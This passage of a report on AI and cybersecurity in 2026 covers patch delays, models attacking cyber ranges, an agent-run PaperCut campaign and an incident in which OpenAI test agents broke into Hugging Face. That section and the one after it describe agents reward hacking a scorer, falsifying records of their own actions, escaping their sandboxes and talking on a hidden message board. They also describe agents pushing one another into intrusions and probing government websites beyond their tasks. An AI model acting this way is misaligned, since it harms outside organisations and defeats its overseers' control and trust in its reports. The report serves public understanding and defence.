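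Faster exploits mainly hurt owners who patch promptly. Suppose attackers have a working exploit six days after a fix comes out. An owner who takes 90 days to install the fix is exposed for 84 days, and one who takes seven days is exposed for one. If agents cut the six days to one, the first owner's exposure grows only slightly, from 84 days to 89, while the second's grows from one day to six.

For owners who are slow to install fixes, the greater danger is that attackers will write exploits for far more than the roughly 1% of published flaws they use now. This had not happened by November. VulnCheck knew of attacks on only two of the 442 flaws it credits to Anthropic. But many of those flaws had been public for only a few months, and some may be of little use to attackers.

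### The PHP flaws of October 2026

PHP is a programming language for web servers, used by WordPress, Drupal and many other website systems. In October 2026 its developers were preparing to disclose two flaws that would let a stranger run code on a server without logging in. Both had a severity rating of 9.2 out of 10. *5 Things To Know About ‘Critical’ PHP Vulnerabilities Exploitation* (Alspach, 2026) reports that details leaked before the planned date. The developers released fixes on 21 October.

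By then, someone outside the project already knew enough to try an attack. Amazon's MadPot is a worldwide network of decoy servers that pose as ordinary machines and record attacks. According to Moses, someone tried to exploit the flaws on one of these decoys on 17 October, while the flaws were still under embargo and four days before their public disclosure. The attempt came through a commercial service that hides its users' addresses. According to EconoTimes' *PHP Patched Two Critical Flaws Amid AI Research and Exploit Attempts* (2026), Amazon could not tell whether the attempt would have worked on a real system. Researchers used AI tools to study the flaws, but it is unclear whether the first attacker did.

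*PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches* (Arghire, 2026) reports large numbers of exploitation attempts soon after the fixes came out. InfoQ's *PHP Patches Two Critical RCE Flaws That Were Already Under Attack* (2026) describes server owners spending the day working out whether they ran PHP at all, where to get the new version, and how to tell whether it had been installed properly. One day after the release, the internet-scanning company Censys counted more than 41 million exposed PHP services on affected versions and about one million on a fixed version, so roughly 2% of the exposed services had the fix.

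The attacks had little success at first. On 23 October, dozens of experts told Greig that none of the attempts had worked (*Reports of PHP bug exploitation attempts grow*, 2026). The security company Sophos had reported a successful attack but then withdrawn the report. Most of the exploits in circulation worked only in test set-ups unlike real servers, because they relied on parts of a program being at known places in memory, and modern operating systems load those parts at unpredictable places.

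VulnCheck's specialists found a way around this protection, though they called the work "far from trivial". So even after attackers have learned from a fix where a flaw is, writing a reliable exploit can be hard. The web applications that exploit_agent targeted may have been easier to exploit, since exploiting a mistake in a website's logic often requires no knowledge of the server's memory.

The security researcher Marcus Hutchins warned that the pause might be short. Someone had already built a scanner that could recognise vulnerable servers remotely, so several attackers probably had lists of targets ready for when a good exploit appeared. By 27 October, six days after the fix, CISA had confirmed that attackers were exploiting the flaws. Trent (2026), in *Security Check-in Quick Hits*, reports that CISA gave US federal agencies until that Thursday to patch. At least some of the evidence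 Trent describes came from decoy servers, so it shows that the exploits had begun to work but not how many real machines attackers had entered.

The federal deadline came eight days after the fix, about a tenth of the time Moody's found typical for exploited flaws. CISA can set such a deadline for federal agencies, but most of the 41 million services don't belong to them.

### Machines that nobody can patch

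Some of those PHP services may be difficult to fix. The developers released fixes for versions 8.2 to 8.5, but Arghire notes that many servers run outdated versions of PHP. An owner whose version is older than 8.2 has to upgrade to get an official fix. The upgrade may break a website written for the old version, and the programmer who wrote it may no longer be available to repair it.

Small connected devices, such as cameras and thermostats, and the equipment that runs critical infrastructure are often harder to patch than servers and rarely receive updates. Chauvin describes several reasons. Some older devices cannot accept an update. Others could accept one, but the programmers who write the underlying software no longer support the hardware. Some open-source projects have no active maintainers, although many systems still run their code, so whoever finds a flaw may have nobody to report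 it to.

Fixes for industrial equipment can be delayed for other reasons. A controller in a water treatment plant may have to run day and night, so installing an update means planning a shutdown. The plant may also need the supplier to confirm that the pumps will behave as before. A pump can last for decades, but most software makers stop issuing fixes long before then, and replacing a working machine because of its software is expensive.

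The number of machines in this position is hard to estimate because a scan of the internet can count exposed web servers but not most devices behind a home router or inside a factory. It could be large, since more than a billion devices contain the faulty Bluetooth software described earlier. Many of their owners will never hear of the flaw, and some of the devices will still be in use after their makers stop supporting them.

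Fixing a flaw in a newer product can put older, unsupported ones at greater risk. Suppose a company fixes a flaw in its current router, and a discontinued model contains the same code. Attackers can study the update and use what they learn against the old model, which will never receive one. If the company kept the flaw secret to protect owners of the old model, owners of the new one would remain exposed to anyone who found the flaw independently. AI agents make independent discovery more likely, so secrecy is becoming a worse choice. The remaining options are to replace the old router or disconnect it from the internet.

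### The cost of patching in a hurry

Faster attacks call for faster patching, but updates can also break systems, as the faulty security update of 2024 did. Careful organisations therefore test each update on a few machines first, and the days or weeks this takes are part of the patch gap.

The number of updates makes this harder. Suppose each patch has one chance in a thousand of breaking something important. A company that installs 30 patches in a month then has about a 3% chance of at least one serious failure, and one that installs 1,400 has about a 75% chance. More testing can lower the risk, but companies have less time to test each patch when there are so many.

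In one week in November 2026, outages hit Microsoft, Apple, JPMorgan Chase, the US Federal Aviation Administration and the National Security Agency. Hendrix and Faler, citing *The Wall Street Journal*, write that these outages suggest the rush to patch is itself breaking things. Large organisations also have outages for other reasons, so five in a week doesn't prove this. Still, these organisations have far more money and staff than a hospital or a town council, and if they can't patch quickly without breaking things, smaller ones will probably do worse.

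An outage caused by one update can also delay the next. An administrator whose last hurried patch stopped the payroll system has good reason to wait longer next time, and that may be when attackers move fastest.

### Whether the flood of patches has peaked

Linus Torvalds, who created Linux and still oversees its kernel, thinks the flood of patches prompted by AI has peaked, according to a 9 November report in *The Register* that Hendrix and Faler cite. His opinion is useful evidence because the kernel is one of the largest open-source projects and AI tools have searched it heavily for flaws.

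Chauvin gives a reason to expect a peak. He estimates that Mythos Preview, together with earlier models and fuzzers, probably found 70 to 80% of the severe flaws in the code it reviewed. If so, no later model will find as many old flaws in that code, because most have already been found. He calls the estimate his best guess, and it applies only to code that somebody has searched.

Jason Clinton, Anthropic's deputy head of security, expects the worst is still to come. Five days after the report on Torvalds, a newspaper quoted him as predicting a "vulnerability tsunami" within a few months, with too little time to patch critical infrastructure. Clinton works for a company that sells the models, but he may know what its unreleased ones can find. Both predictions could be right, since Torvalds was describing patches and Clinton was talking about infrastructure that is slow to install them. By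 early November, roughly 28,000 of the possible flaws on Anthropic's dashboard had neither gone through an outside review nor reached a maintainer, which suggests that plenty of work remains.

Even if the number of new patches really did peak, owners would get relief only later. If a company receives 100 patches a week and can install 60, its backlog grows by 40 a week. If the flow then falls to 80, the backlog still grows by 20 a week.

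## How well agents break into networks and what attackers have done with them

An unpatched flaw usually gets an intruder into one machine, but what the intruder wants is often on another. In the library example, the flaw was in the catalogue server and the money was in the payroll system. Moving between machines takes different skills from writing an exploit, so an agent that can only write exploits may do little damage.

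An agent that writes an exploit can practise on its own copy of the program, crashing and restarting it repeatedly and seeing at once whether each attempt worked. An intruder on a live network has no practice copy and has to find out which machines exist and which of them matter, try credentials without locking the accounts, and keep track of everything for hours, while any careless step can alert the owner.

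Testers measure single skills with capture-the-flag tasks, puzzles in which the solver breaks into a program to retrieve a hidden piece of text. In April 2026 the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) reported that Mythos Preview succeeded on 73% of AISI's expert-level tasks. No model could complete tasks at that level before April 2025. But AISI points out that real attacks require a chain of dozens of steps across several machines, which takes human experts hours, days or weeks.

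### Test networks

To measure this second skill, testers build a cyber range, a simulated network that an agent can attack without harming anyone. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* describes its ranges, in which experts set up the machines with a chain of flaws, so that an agent has to get through one stage to reach the next. The agent starts with only access to the network.

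AISI's range The Last Ones has about 20 machines in four subnetworks. The full attack takes 32 steps, from looking around to taking over the network, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours. A run can use at most 100 million tokens, the short pieces of text that models read and write. AISI runs each model about ten times because the same model can finish the attack in one run and get stuck in another.

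| AISI's report (2026) | Model | Range | Runs that finished the attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| April | Claude Mythos Preview | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 |
| April | GPT-5.5 | The Last Ones | 2 of 10 |
| May | Mythos Preview, newer version | The Last Ones | 6 of 10 |
| May | Mythos Preview, newer version | Cooling Tower | 3 of 10 |
| December | GPT-5.6 Sol | Zero Energy | None |
| December | GPT-6 Astra | Zero Energy | 11 of 11 |
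| December | GPT-6.2 Astra | Zero Energy | 12 of 12 |

Mythos Preview was the first model to finish The Last Ones. It completed an average of 22 of the 32 steps, compared with 16 for Opus 4.6, according to The Decoder, a technology news site. Its lead over other companies' models was brief. Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026) reported GPT-5.5's result within a month, and the difference between three successes and two in ten runs is too small to show which model is better. The newer version of Mythos Preview was also the first model to complete AISI's second range, Cooling Tower, according to Shah's *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (2026).

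These figures may understate what the models could do, since the April results were still improving when the runs reached the token limit. But the ranges had no defenders and no penalty for setting off an alarm. They also always had a way through, which may not be true of a well-run company's network.

### Zero Energy

AISI built its hardest range, Zero Energy, without planting a route through it, so the range lacks that guarantee. It took five months to design, build and secure. The security company SpecterOps helped build it, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre helped review the design.

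The range imitates the network of a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) describes three separate parts, for office work, management and research. Administrators have a dedicated workstation, the network signs or encrypts its internal traffic, and the machines run software that looks for malicious activity. The agent began on a computer connected to the network but had no credentials for it. AISI told it to gain administrator control of the research systems and gave it no further guidance.

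AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both models succeeded in every completed run. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, while GPT-6 Astra's took 42.6 hours and cost $429. *GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote that the institute had "expected this range to hold for a lot longer".

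The models did original security research, which AISI had not seen on its earlier ranges. They guessed how the hardened services worked, designed experiments to test their guesses, and built or repaired their own tools.

The biggest difference between Zero Energy and a large company's network is that no security staff or defensive AI monitored it or responded to the intrusion, though automatic protection ran on the machines. In 15 hours, a competent security team would have many chances to notice an intruder and cut off access. Most small organisations have no such team, so the test is fairly realistic for them in this respect.

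A misconfigured router also let the agents reach protected internal services without first breaking into the outer machines, which AISI had not intended. This probably made the task easier, but GPT-5.6 Sol still failed every time.

AISI had switched off a Windows feature that isolates stored credentials because it did not work well in the simulation. The machines also lacked any patches from September onwards, so they were more than two months behind when AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra in November. Real owners often take at least that long to patch, so this delay is less unrealistic than it may seem.

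The effect of the network's size on the result is harder to judge. Zero Energy is small, with no cloud services, no real users and no legacy systems. A larger network would give the agent more to search and keep track of. But old machines that nobody can patch and employees who fall for fake emails would also give the agent more ways in.

AISI tested the models with their safeguards off, so the results don't show what a customer could do with GPT-6.2 Astra through OpenAI's service. They still support OpenAI's own rating of both models as "Critical" for cyber capability.

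Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* separately found that the newer model is better at attacks, but its tests also include more that the models can't yet do. On Irregular's tests of complete attacks, GPT-6 Astra succeeded 59% of the time on average, compared with 27% for GPT-5.6 Sol. On challenges that required finding unknown flaws in real software and hardware, GPT-6 Astra solved 63% of the easy ones and 39% of the hard ones. Neither model solved any in the top category, "Elite".

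### How far behind open-weight models are

Most criminals can't get GPT-6.2 Astra with its safeguards off, but they can use an open-weight model. Defenders therefore have roughly as long to prepare as the best open models take to catch up with the best closed ones.

In July 2026 AISI estimated this lag at four to seven months, compared with six to ten months through most of 2025. The best open-weight model it tested, GLM-5.2 from the Chinese company Zhipu AI, was about four months behind on single-skill tasks and nearly seven months behind on The Last Ones, which tests whether a model can work through a network. AISI treats the range comparison as weaker evidence because it used only a few ranges.

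Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* found that a later model, GLM-5.3, scored as high on Epoch AI's index of cybersecurity tests as the best closed models had six to seven months earlier. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* dates this result to 16 October 2026.

In July it was unclear whether open-weight models would repeat the large jump that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had made in the spring, but one had done so by the end of the year. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that Kimi K3.1 Pro, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, matched Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 on three new ranges with stronger security. Neither model completed AISI's hardest range. Moonshot released the weights in November, about five months after Anthropic released Mythos 5 in June. If open-weight models continue to lag by four to seven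 months, one as capable as GPT-6.2 Astra will appear between about March and June 2027.

Safeguards on open-weight models do little to delay attackers. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) found that simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time in simulated tests. The same techniques failed against Claude models with safeguards. The researchers work for Anthropic, which competes with GLM-5.3's developer, Zhipu AI, but a US government testing centre also assessed GLM-5.3 in September and ranked it the most capable open-weight model for cyber tasks.

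At least one attacker seems to have chosen a model because it had fewer guardrails. *DeepSeek Became the Attack Engine Because It Had the Fewest Guardrails* (Callahan, 2026) describes a case that Unit 42, Palo Alto Networks' research team, traced in July. A Chinese-speaking attacker tried Claude, OpenAI's Codex and several other AI tools before settling on a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek.

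Open models are also cheap to run. AISI estimates that a run of 100 million tokens on The Last Ones cost about $85 with Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. DeepSeek didn't get as far, but an attacker could make about 70 attempts with it for the price of one with Opus.

A comparison of models can also overstate the lag, because a model's results depend on the software that runs it. The consulting company Booz Allen tested 18 models on breaking into a live network, and only Claude Mythos finished. *Booz Allen ranked 18 AI models on hacking* (Constantin, 2026) reports that a cheap piece of added software then closed the gap. AISI made no special effort to improve the open models' results in July, so it may have slightly overestimated the lag.

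### The PaperCut campaign

Attackers have been using agents against real networks since at least 2025. Security Today's *AI Used as Part of Sophisticated Espionage Campaign* (2025) describes an operation against large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Researchers believed it was the first large cyberattack carried out with little human intervention. The operation succeeded in only a few cases.

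A campaign in August and September 2026 succeeded against hundreds of victims that used PaperCut, a program that schools, libraries and offices install to manage printing. The security company GreyNoise, which runs a network of sensors that attract attackers, had been tracking one of the attacker's servers since July and later published a detailed timeline.

PaperCut published a security advisory on 27 August. On the afternoon of 31 August, a person or group who probably speaks Russian downloaded the advisory and the versions of the software from before and after the fix. The attacker's agents used these to develop exploits, then tested them in a small practice network. The agents ran on Codex, OpenAI's program for directing coding agents, but used a model from DeepSeek.

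The attacker broke into a real server in Australia just under four hours after starting, and took full control of that organisation's network about two hours later. The next morning the attacker launched hundreds of agents at a list of targets. The agents entered 11 organisations in the first 26 seconds and 78 in the first hour. By the afternoon of 2 September they had entered at least 440 servers. GreyNoise could identify 395 of the organisations that owned them, in 48 countries.

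The attacker did not have to supervise every step. The system automatically found and fixed a bug that appeared in the attack software during the campaign. But someone had chosen which software to target and set up the servers, and once, early on, the agents stopped to ask for permission to continue.

Entering a print server is only the first stage of taking over a network. The agents collected credentials from 280 of the 440 servers but gained full control at only 12 organisations. The attacker had not yet tried to go further at many of the others, so the gap doesn't measure how often the agents failed. The 12 takeovers took between 5 and 144 minutes, with one American high school taken over in seven. A defender there would have had far less time to stop the agents than the 15 hours of a typical Zero Energy run.

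Ordinary precautions worked when owners took them. Anyone who installed PaperCut's fix within four days of the announcement was protected before the main wave of attacks. In at least one case, a Cloudflare firewall that filters incoming web traffic blocked the attack.

The attacker also had trouble controlling the agents. A list left over from earlier campaigns named 28 countries to avoid, beginning with Russia and China. Russian-speaking criminals often spare Russia and its neighbours so that local police leave them alone. GreyNoise nevertheless counted 20 servers in countries on the list, including nine in South Africa, five in Brazil and one each in China and Kazakhstan.

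GreyNoise describes this as agents deviating from their instructions but does not know why it happened. The agents may instead have followed the list but had the wrong location for some servers, because the attacker used a free database to work out which country each internet address belonged to, and such databases contain mistakes. Either way, the result was the same for the owners of the 20 servers. Attackers who want to limit an attack may be unable to, whether they are criminals or a government that wants to spare hospitals.

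GreyNoise could not tell whether the attacker planned to steal data, demand ransoms or pass the access on to other criminals.

### Why small targets are less safe than before

Of the 440 servers, 204 belonged to schools, universities and other educational organisations, and another 13 to libraries and archives. GreyNoise thinks this probably reflects who buys PaperCut. Few of these organisations would have been worth a day of a skilled intruder's time. Many weak networks have been fairly safe because a specialist's time cost more than anything there was to steal.

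Suppose, using invented numbers, that a school's network is worth $1,500 to a criminal, who could sell the access or demand a small ransom. A skilled person needs 20 hours to attempt the break-in, values that time at $100 an hour, and succeeds half the time. An agent succeeds only one time in five, but each attempt costs $60.

| | Skilled person | Agent |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of one attempt | $2,000 | $60 |
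| Chance of success | 50% | 20% |
| Average cost per successful break-in | $4,000 | $300 |

The average cost of a success is the cost of an attempt divided by the chance that it works. An attack makes money, on average, if the target is worth more than that. The skilled person would lose money on the school, spending $4,000 to gain $1,500. The agent is much worse at the job but spends only $300 per success, for a profit of $1,200. Every target worth between $300 and $4,000 is now profitable to attack, and there are far more small organisations than large ones.

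The skilled person's time is also limited. At 20 hours per attempt, one person can make about 100 attempts a year and will spend them on the richest targets. They would skip even a school worth $5,000 as long as 100 other targets were worth more. A criminal using agents can attack both the school and a bank, because each additional attempt costs only $60.

Automated attacks on small targets are much older than AI, and criminals were already demanding ransoms from schools and town councils before they had agents. A simple script can try the same steps on a million machines, but it fails when a network differs from what the script's author expected. Before agents, a person then had to take over. Agents can adapt to the difference cheaply, so the invented $60 matters more for networks that need some individual attention than for those a script could already enter.

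After breaking in, an attacker still has to find a buyer or negotiate the ransom, and then move the money without being caught. If this takes $1,300 of human time per victim, the school is no longer worth attacking, since each success costs $1,600 and brings in $1,500. The PaperCut attacker entered hundreds of networks and then left most of them alone for days, which might mean the follow-up had become the slow part. Agents could take over some of the follow-up too.

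By the same arithmetic, a basic precaution can make a small network unprofitable to attack even if it doesn't stop every attempt. If it lowers the agent's chance of success from 20% to 2%, the average cost of a successful break-in rises from $300 to $3,000, twice what the school is worth to the attacker.

### Why attackers still use few of the flaws

VulnCheck has found that the share of published flaws that attackers exploit has stayed near 1.4%, even though attacks have become so cheap. The number of exploited flaws has grown, but only in line with the total. This is good evidence that most new flaws do not lead to attacks. It is weaker evidence about how many organisations get hacked, because it counts flaws and not victims. The PaperCut attacker needed only two new flaws to enter 440 servers, so agents could cause many more break-ins without changing the share.

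Attackers also have little need for new flaws while the old ones work. Sanabria (2026) argued in September, in *There's now a Cyber Weapon Index*, that opportunistic attackers still have plenty of years-old flaws to use. Sanabria saw clear evidence that attackers use AI to write more convincing scam emails, copy websites and carry out parts of attacks, but little evidence that they commonly use it to create zero-days. The PaperCut case fits this, since its two main flaws already had a fix, and in some networks the agents gained full control through flaws that had been in the public catalogue since 2021.

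Epoch AI noted in June that some sceptics had pointed out that GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview on many tests, yet its release did not lead to a catastrophe. That counts against the most alarming predictions about the spring models. But GPT-5.5 had safeguards, and attackers have had a similarly capable open-weight model only since the autumn, so its effects have had little time to appear.

By October some observers thought the harm had begun. Lambert (2026), in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, discusses a run of critical flaws in PHP, the code-hosting software GitLab and other products, which people named "Black October". Lambert's best guess was that the attention had brought in more people and money to patch the internet. Lambert took the strain on incident responders as a sign that the system was working.

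Sanabria's rule of thumb is that attackers do no extra work unless forced to. If so, the share of flaws that attackers exploit is low partly because owners leave so many old ones open. Faster patching would push attackers towards newer flaws, and agents have made that switch cheaper. In a test that Epoch AI published on 29 October, GLM-5.3 turned Firefox fixes that users had not yet received into working exploits for about $1,000 each.

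## Agents that break into systems nobody told them to attack

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. Nobody wanted this break-in, unlike those in the PaperCut campaign, and OpenAI took about a week to find out about it.

Two detailed accounts appeared on 26 August. One is a technical report by OpenAI, and the other is *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra are from METR, a group that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, and Ryan Greenblatt is from Redwood Research, which studies how to keep AI systems under control. Their investigation drew on six days at OpenAI's offices, about 1,300 transcripts of agents' work, and the messages the agents had sent each other. OpenAI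 did not pay for the investigation but could remove confidential details from it. The investigators had far too much text to read, so they left much of the analysis to AI agents. They describe these agents as often unreliable, so their counts are approximate.

### How the agents found one another

OpenAI trains its models partly by reinforcement learning. A model attempts many tasks, an automatic grader scores the attempts, and training makes the behaviour that led to high scores more likely. Each agent works in its own sandbox. OpenAI had switched off internet access in many of these sandboxes and intended most agents to work alone.

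But agents often need to install software, so OpenAI let them fetch it from Artifactory, a package storage service it ran on its own network. Many agents used this service through a single shared login. The service could reach the internet because it had to download packages.

On 8 May an agent received a spreadsheet task that OpenAI had unintentionally made impossible, because it depended on Google Drive files the agent could not open. Still looking for a way to finish, the agent tried to reach the internet through Artifactory, a package service. The attempt failed but left a file behind. Four days later another agent needed a protein database that it could not reach. It guessed that other agents might have the file and left a note on Artifactory asking them to upload it. From 13 May other agents found such notes and added their own, turning Artifactory into a message board. By 26 May agents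 were getting onto the internet through a flaw in Artifactory, partly by using information from the board.

An OpenAI team noticed some of this in late May, but the tests went on. In late June, agents taking a hacking test called ExploitGym used a previously unknown flaw to become administrators of Artifactory. A monitoring tool raised an alarm on 27 June. The staff on call traced it to the test and even to the message board, but advised that there was no need to stop. The agents kept their access for another week, until they used the service so heavily that it crashed.

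OpenAI then rebuilt the service, which erased the board as a side effect, and reported the flaw to Artifactory's maker, JFrog. It resumed the hacking tests on 7 July. The managers who handled the crash did not know how much the agents had been communicating, so they fixed a security flaw but did not address the wider problem. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes these events as a series of missed warnings.

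### The attack on Hugging Face

In ExploitGym, an agent receives a program with a known flaw and has to write a working exploit for it. The agent proves it succeeded by retrieving a hidden text called the flag, as in other capture-the-flag tasks. On 8 July, OpenAI began experiments that ran tens of thousands of agents on this test. Some ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI also sells to customers. Others ran on a research model that OpenAI had trained to be unusually persistent and did not intend to release.

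That evening an agent with a task it couldn't solve set up a new message board on the rebuilt service and asked for help. More than 50 agents found it within a few hours. By 13 July about 1,200 agents had used the board to exchange over 70,000 messages and files.

The agents soon worked out how to produce the correct flag for any task without writing the exploit. This would have been enough to pass, because OpenAI's scorer didn't check whether an agent got its flag in the intended way. But some of the agents had read the published paper on ExploitGym, which describes such a check, and assumed that the scorer made it too. The agents spent the next few days trying to find out how the scorer worked and how to fool it, for instance by falsifying the records of their own actions.

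Some agents reasoned that Hugging Face might hold other runs of the test, which could show how the scorer worked. On 10 July, one of them found 14 Hugging Face credentials in a public dataset and posted them on the board. The next day, agents discovered previously unknown flaws in Hugging Face's own software, and hundreds dropped other projects to join the attack. About 700 took part. In less than 13 hours, they went from running commands on one server to having administrator-level access across several groups of servers. They ran code on 41 servers, downloaded four private code repositories, and collected credentials for the company's cloud accounts and internal messaging. They also used an exposed login and an unprotected application that belonged to customers of two other companies.

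Each stage relied on one of three weaknesses: a shared internal service, previously unknown flaws, or credentials that people had left in public. Using the exposed credentials took no hacking skill.

The attack slowed sharply on 12 July. By that morning, many agents' runs had ended, including those of all the main coordinators Wijk and colleagues identified, and the attack had revealed little about the scorer. The investigators do not know why so many runs ended at about the same time.

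Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July. According to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026), the company had reconstructed more than 17,000 recorded events and concluded that an autonomous agent system was responsible, but could not tell whose model was behind it. On 17 July OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a worried customer to ask whether the intruder had touched OpenAI's data. Meanwhile, OpenAI's agents were breaking further into its own research systems, and on 19 July they set off an alarm by taking full control of a group of servers. OpenAI linked its agents to the Hugging Face intrusion on 20 July, after finding Hugging Face credentials among the files they had stored.

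Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's own account, told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things" and had behaved somewhat cautiously. An intruder with the same access but a different goal could have deleted data or tampered with software that many other companies download.

### Why the agents did it

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) names four patterns behind the incident: reward hacking, persistence on tasks that seemed impossible, unauthorised communication, and agents taking over each other's goals.

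Impossible tasks seem to have started this behavior. ExploitGym accidentally included some flaws that can't be exploited in the way the test requires, so an agent given one of them can only give up or cheat. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks (22%), and those 198 accounted for 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. An unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to be discussed as a solved one. Some of the 198 may be very hard rather than impossible.

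Reward hacking means getting a high score by a route that the task's makers did not intend. The agents had practised this in training. In one exercise, an agent had to recreate a software library without seeing the original. It found a flaw in the test set-up, copied the original, and received a high score. Another agent had to publish a post with a particular time on a mock social media site that offered no way to set it. The agent searched its environment, found that its browser had far more power over the machine than it should have, used this to change the time, and was also rewarded. OpenAI reviewed one of the training runs behind the research model and found that this kind of probing had become more common as training went on.

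The agents rarely gave up, which made things worse. OpenAI allowed some of them far more reasoning than its customers can buy, and agents that reasoned for longer were more likely to use the message board. This may be partly because they had more time to come across it.

The influence of other agents is the newest of these causes. One agent that was about to run unauthorised code at Hugging Face wrote in its reasoning that it should not harm real systems, and paused. Another agent then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first treated the message as authorisation. Wijk and colleagues found that agents often recognised the attack as unethical and outside their task but joined anyway, because they thought it would help the group's research into cheating and because they were generally inclined to help their peers. More than 90% of the 533 agents active on the board during the attack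 quickly joined the attack.

Some agents refused. One wrote that the others were "clearly unethical" and left. Another proposed emailing the owner of a dataset to ask for access, but the idea was rejected on the board because the owner was a real person outside the test. A few disrupted the transfer of private data. But Jordan Schneider, who hosts the *ChinaTalk* podcast, pointed out that no agent had told the humans. If one agent refuses without telling a human, the other 700 can keep attacking Hugging Face.

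OpenAI's technical report describes the agents as looking for solutions to their tasks, whereas Wijk and colleagues think most of them were trying to understand the grader. OpenAI's shorter summary largely matches the second view. The difference matters for prevention because, if agents were only looking for answers, test makers could protect a test by keeping the answers offline. Agents trying to fool a grader have a reason to attack anything that might reveal how it works, and in this case they did so because they expected a check that did not exist.

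Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, notes that OpenAI did not publish the prompt it gave the agents. Without it, outsiders can't tell whether the agents ignored a clear rule against leaving the test environment or had no such rule.

### Other systems that agents probed

The Hugging Face incident prompted OpenAI and several outside groups to search old records for similar behaviour. They found many examples, most of them much milder.

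By 26 September OpenAI had notified more than 100 organisations of what it called "misaligned agent activity", according to TechSpot's *OpenAI's rogue AI problem grows as more than 100 organizations receive warnings* (2026). The number of break-ins could be lower, because Sabin reports only that the agents may have accessed these organisations' systems during testing, and that many of the cases involved databases and websites open to the public. IANS's *OpenAI alerts over 100 organisations of AI agent incidents* (2026) adds that OpenAI was still reviewing about 50 petabytes of data, and that Hugging Face remained the most severe case it had found.

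Outside researchers had to work from traces that agents left on public services. Agents without normal internet access had discovered that some websites will fetch a page on a visitor's behalf. Two such sites, urlquery.net, which checks web pages for security threats, and Arquivo.pt, a Portuguese web archive, keep public records of what they fetch. Researchers from Transluce, which studies the behaviour of AI models, and the security company Corridor searched these records. They found about 30,000 page checks that may have come from agents, and good evidence of agent activity from 6 March onwards, two months before the first note on OpenAI's message board. They linked at least some of this activity to OpenAI (Cable, Chiu and colleagues, 2026, *Early rogue AI agent activity and attempts to hack found on urlquery.net*).

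The agents in these records seem to have been answering research questions. Most of what they did was aggressive but ordinary data collection. In a few cases they also tried to exploit security flaws:

| Date in 2026 | Target | What the agents were apparently looking for |
|---|---|---|
| 28 May | Data USA, a public statistics site | University statistics |
| 28 May and 9 June | Library and Archives Canada | Divorce records from 1905 to 1911 |
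| 17 June | US Department of Education | School statistics |
| 20–21 June | Australian Institute of Health and Welfare | Health and prescription statistics |

The American and Canadian government cases come from a second report, *AI Agents Targeted U.S. and Canadian Government Websites*. Cable, Chiu and colleagues (2026) counted more than 200,000 requests to the Department of Education's site and matched them to a question in a public test of web research. The question asks which of four states had the most school counsellors relative to the number of students reported as victims of racial harassment or bullying. The traffic included one crude attempt to get past the site's filters, which failed, and the department saw no effect on its services. More than 10,000 of the requests carried a label beginning with "oai", which points to OpenAI.

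The case of the divorce records, mentioned earlier, is less certain. Of 899 requests to the Canadian archive, 13 carried attacks, all of which apparently failed. The researchers could see the requests but not the agent's instructions or reasoning, so they inferred its task from its searches. The methods resembled those of OpenAI's agents, but the researchers did not confidently attribute the requests to OpenAI. Still, it is hard to see why a person would have directed an attack to answer a question about century-old divorces.

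Cable and colleagues found no case in the data for their second report where an agent reached non-public information. But the Australian government disclosed that an OpenAI agent had gained unauthorised access to non-public government information, according to *OpenAI Agents Probed Websites for Vulnerabilities While Fetching Public Data* (Kovacs, 2026). Majid, Sosnoski and colleagues (2026) spent 48 hours examining the public traces for *Rogue Agents Investigation* and found that agents had got into staging environments, the unfinished copies of websites that developers use for testing. They could not rule out access to sensitive data, because some of the agents' methods had left records erased or inaccessible.

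These cases also involve exposed credentials. Fortune (2026) describes agents that used access keys from an obscure code-sharing page to collect FBI crime statistics. The keys would have worked for anyone who found them. The statistics were public, and the keys only got the agents past restrictions on automated visitors.

Other companies' agents behave in similar ways. *We found a Chinese fleet* (Eicher, Elasky and colleagues, 2026) traced a large group of agents on Tencent's cloud platform that were answering everyday questions about places in China. Between 28 September and 8 October, these agents worked around a map service's protections and used credentials that other websites had exposed. Most of their attempts failed, and the researchers found no sign that the agents were cooperating. A volunteer investigation listed on Transluce's *Incident Investigations* found that agents running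 on MiniMax, GLM and Grok models had tried to get past registration and robot checks during test runs, but it could not establish that any had succeeded. One company's training alone therefore does not explain why agents try to get past access barriers. So far, large-scale cooperation between agents has been found mostly at OpenAI, perhaps partly because OpenAI has released much more data.

### Would ordinary security have been enough?

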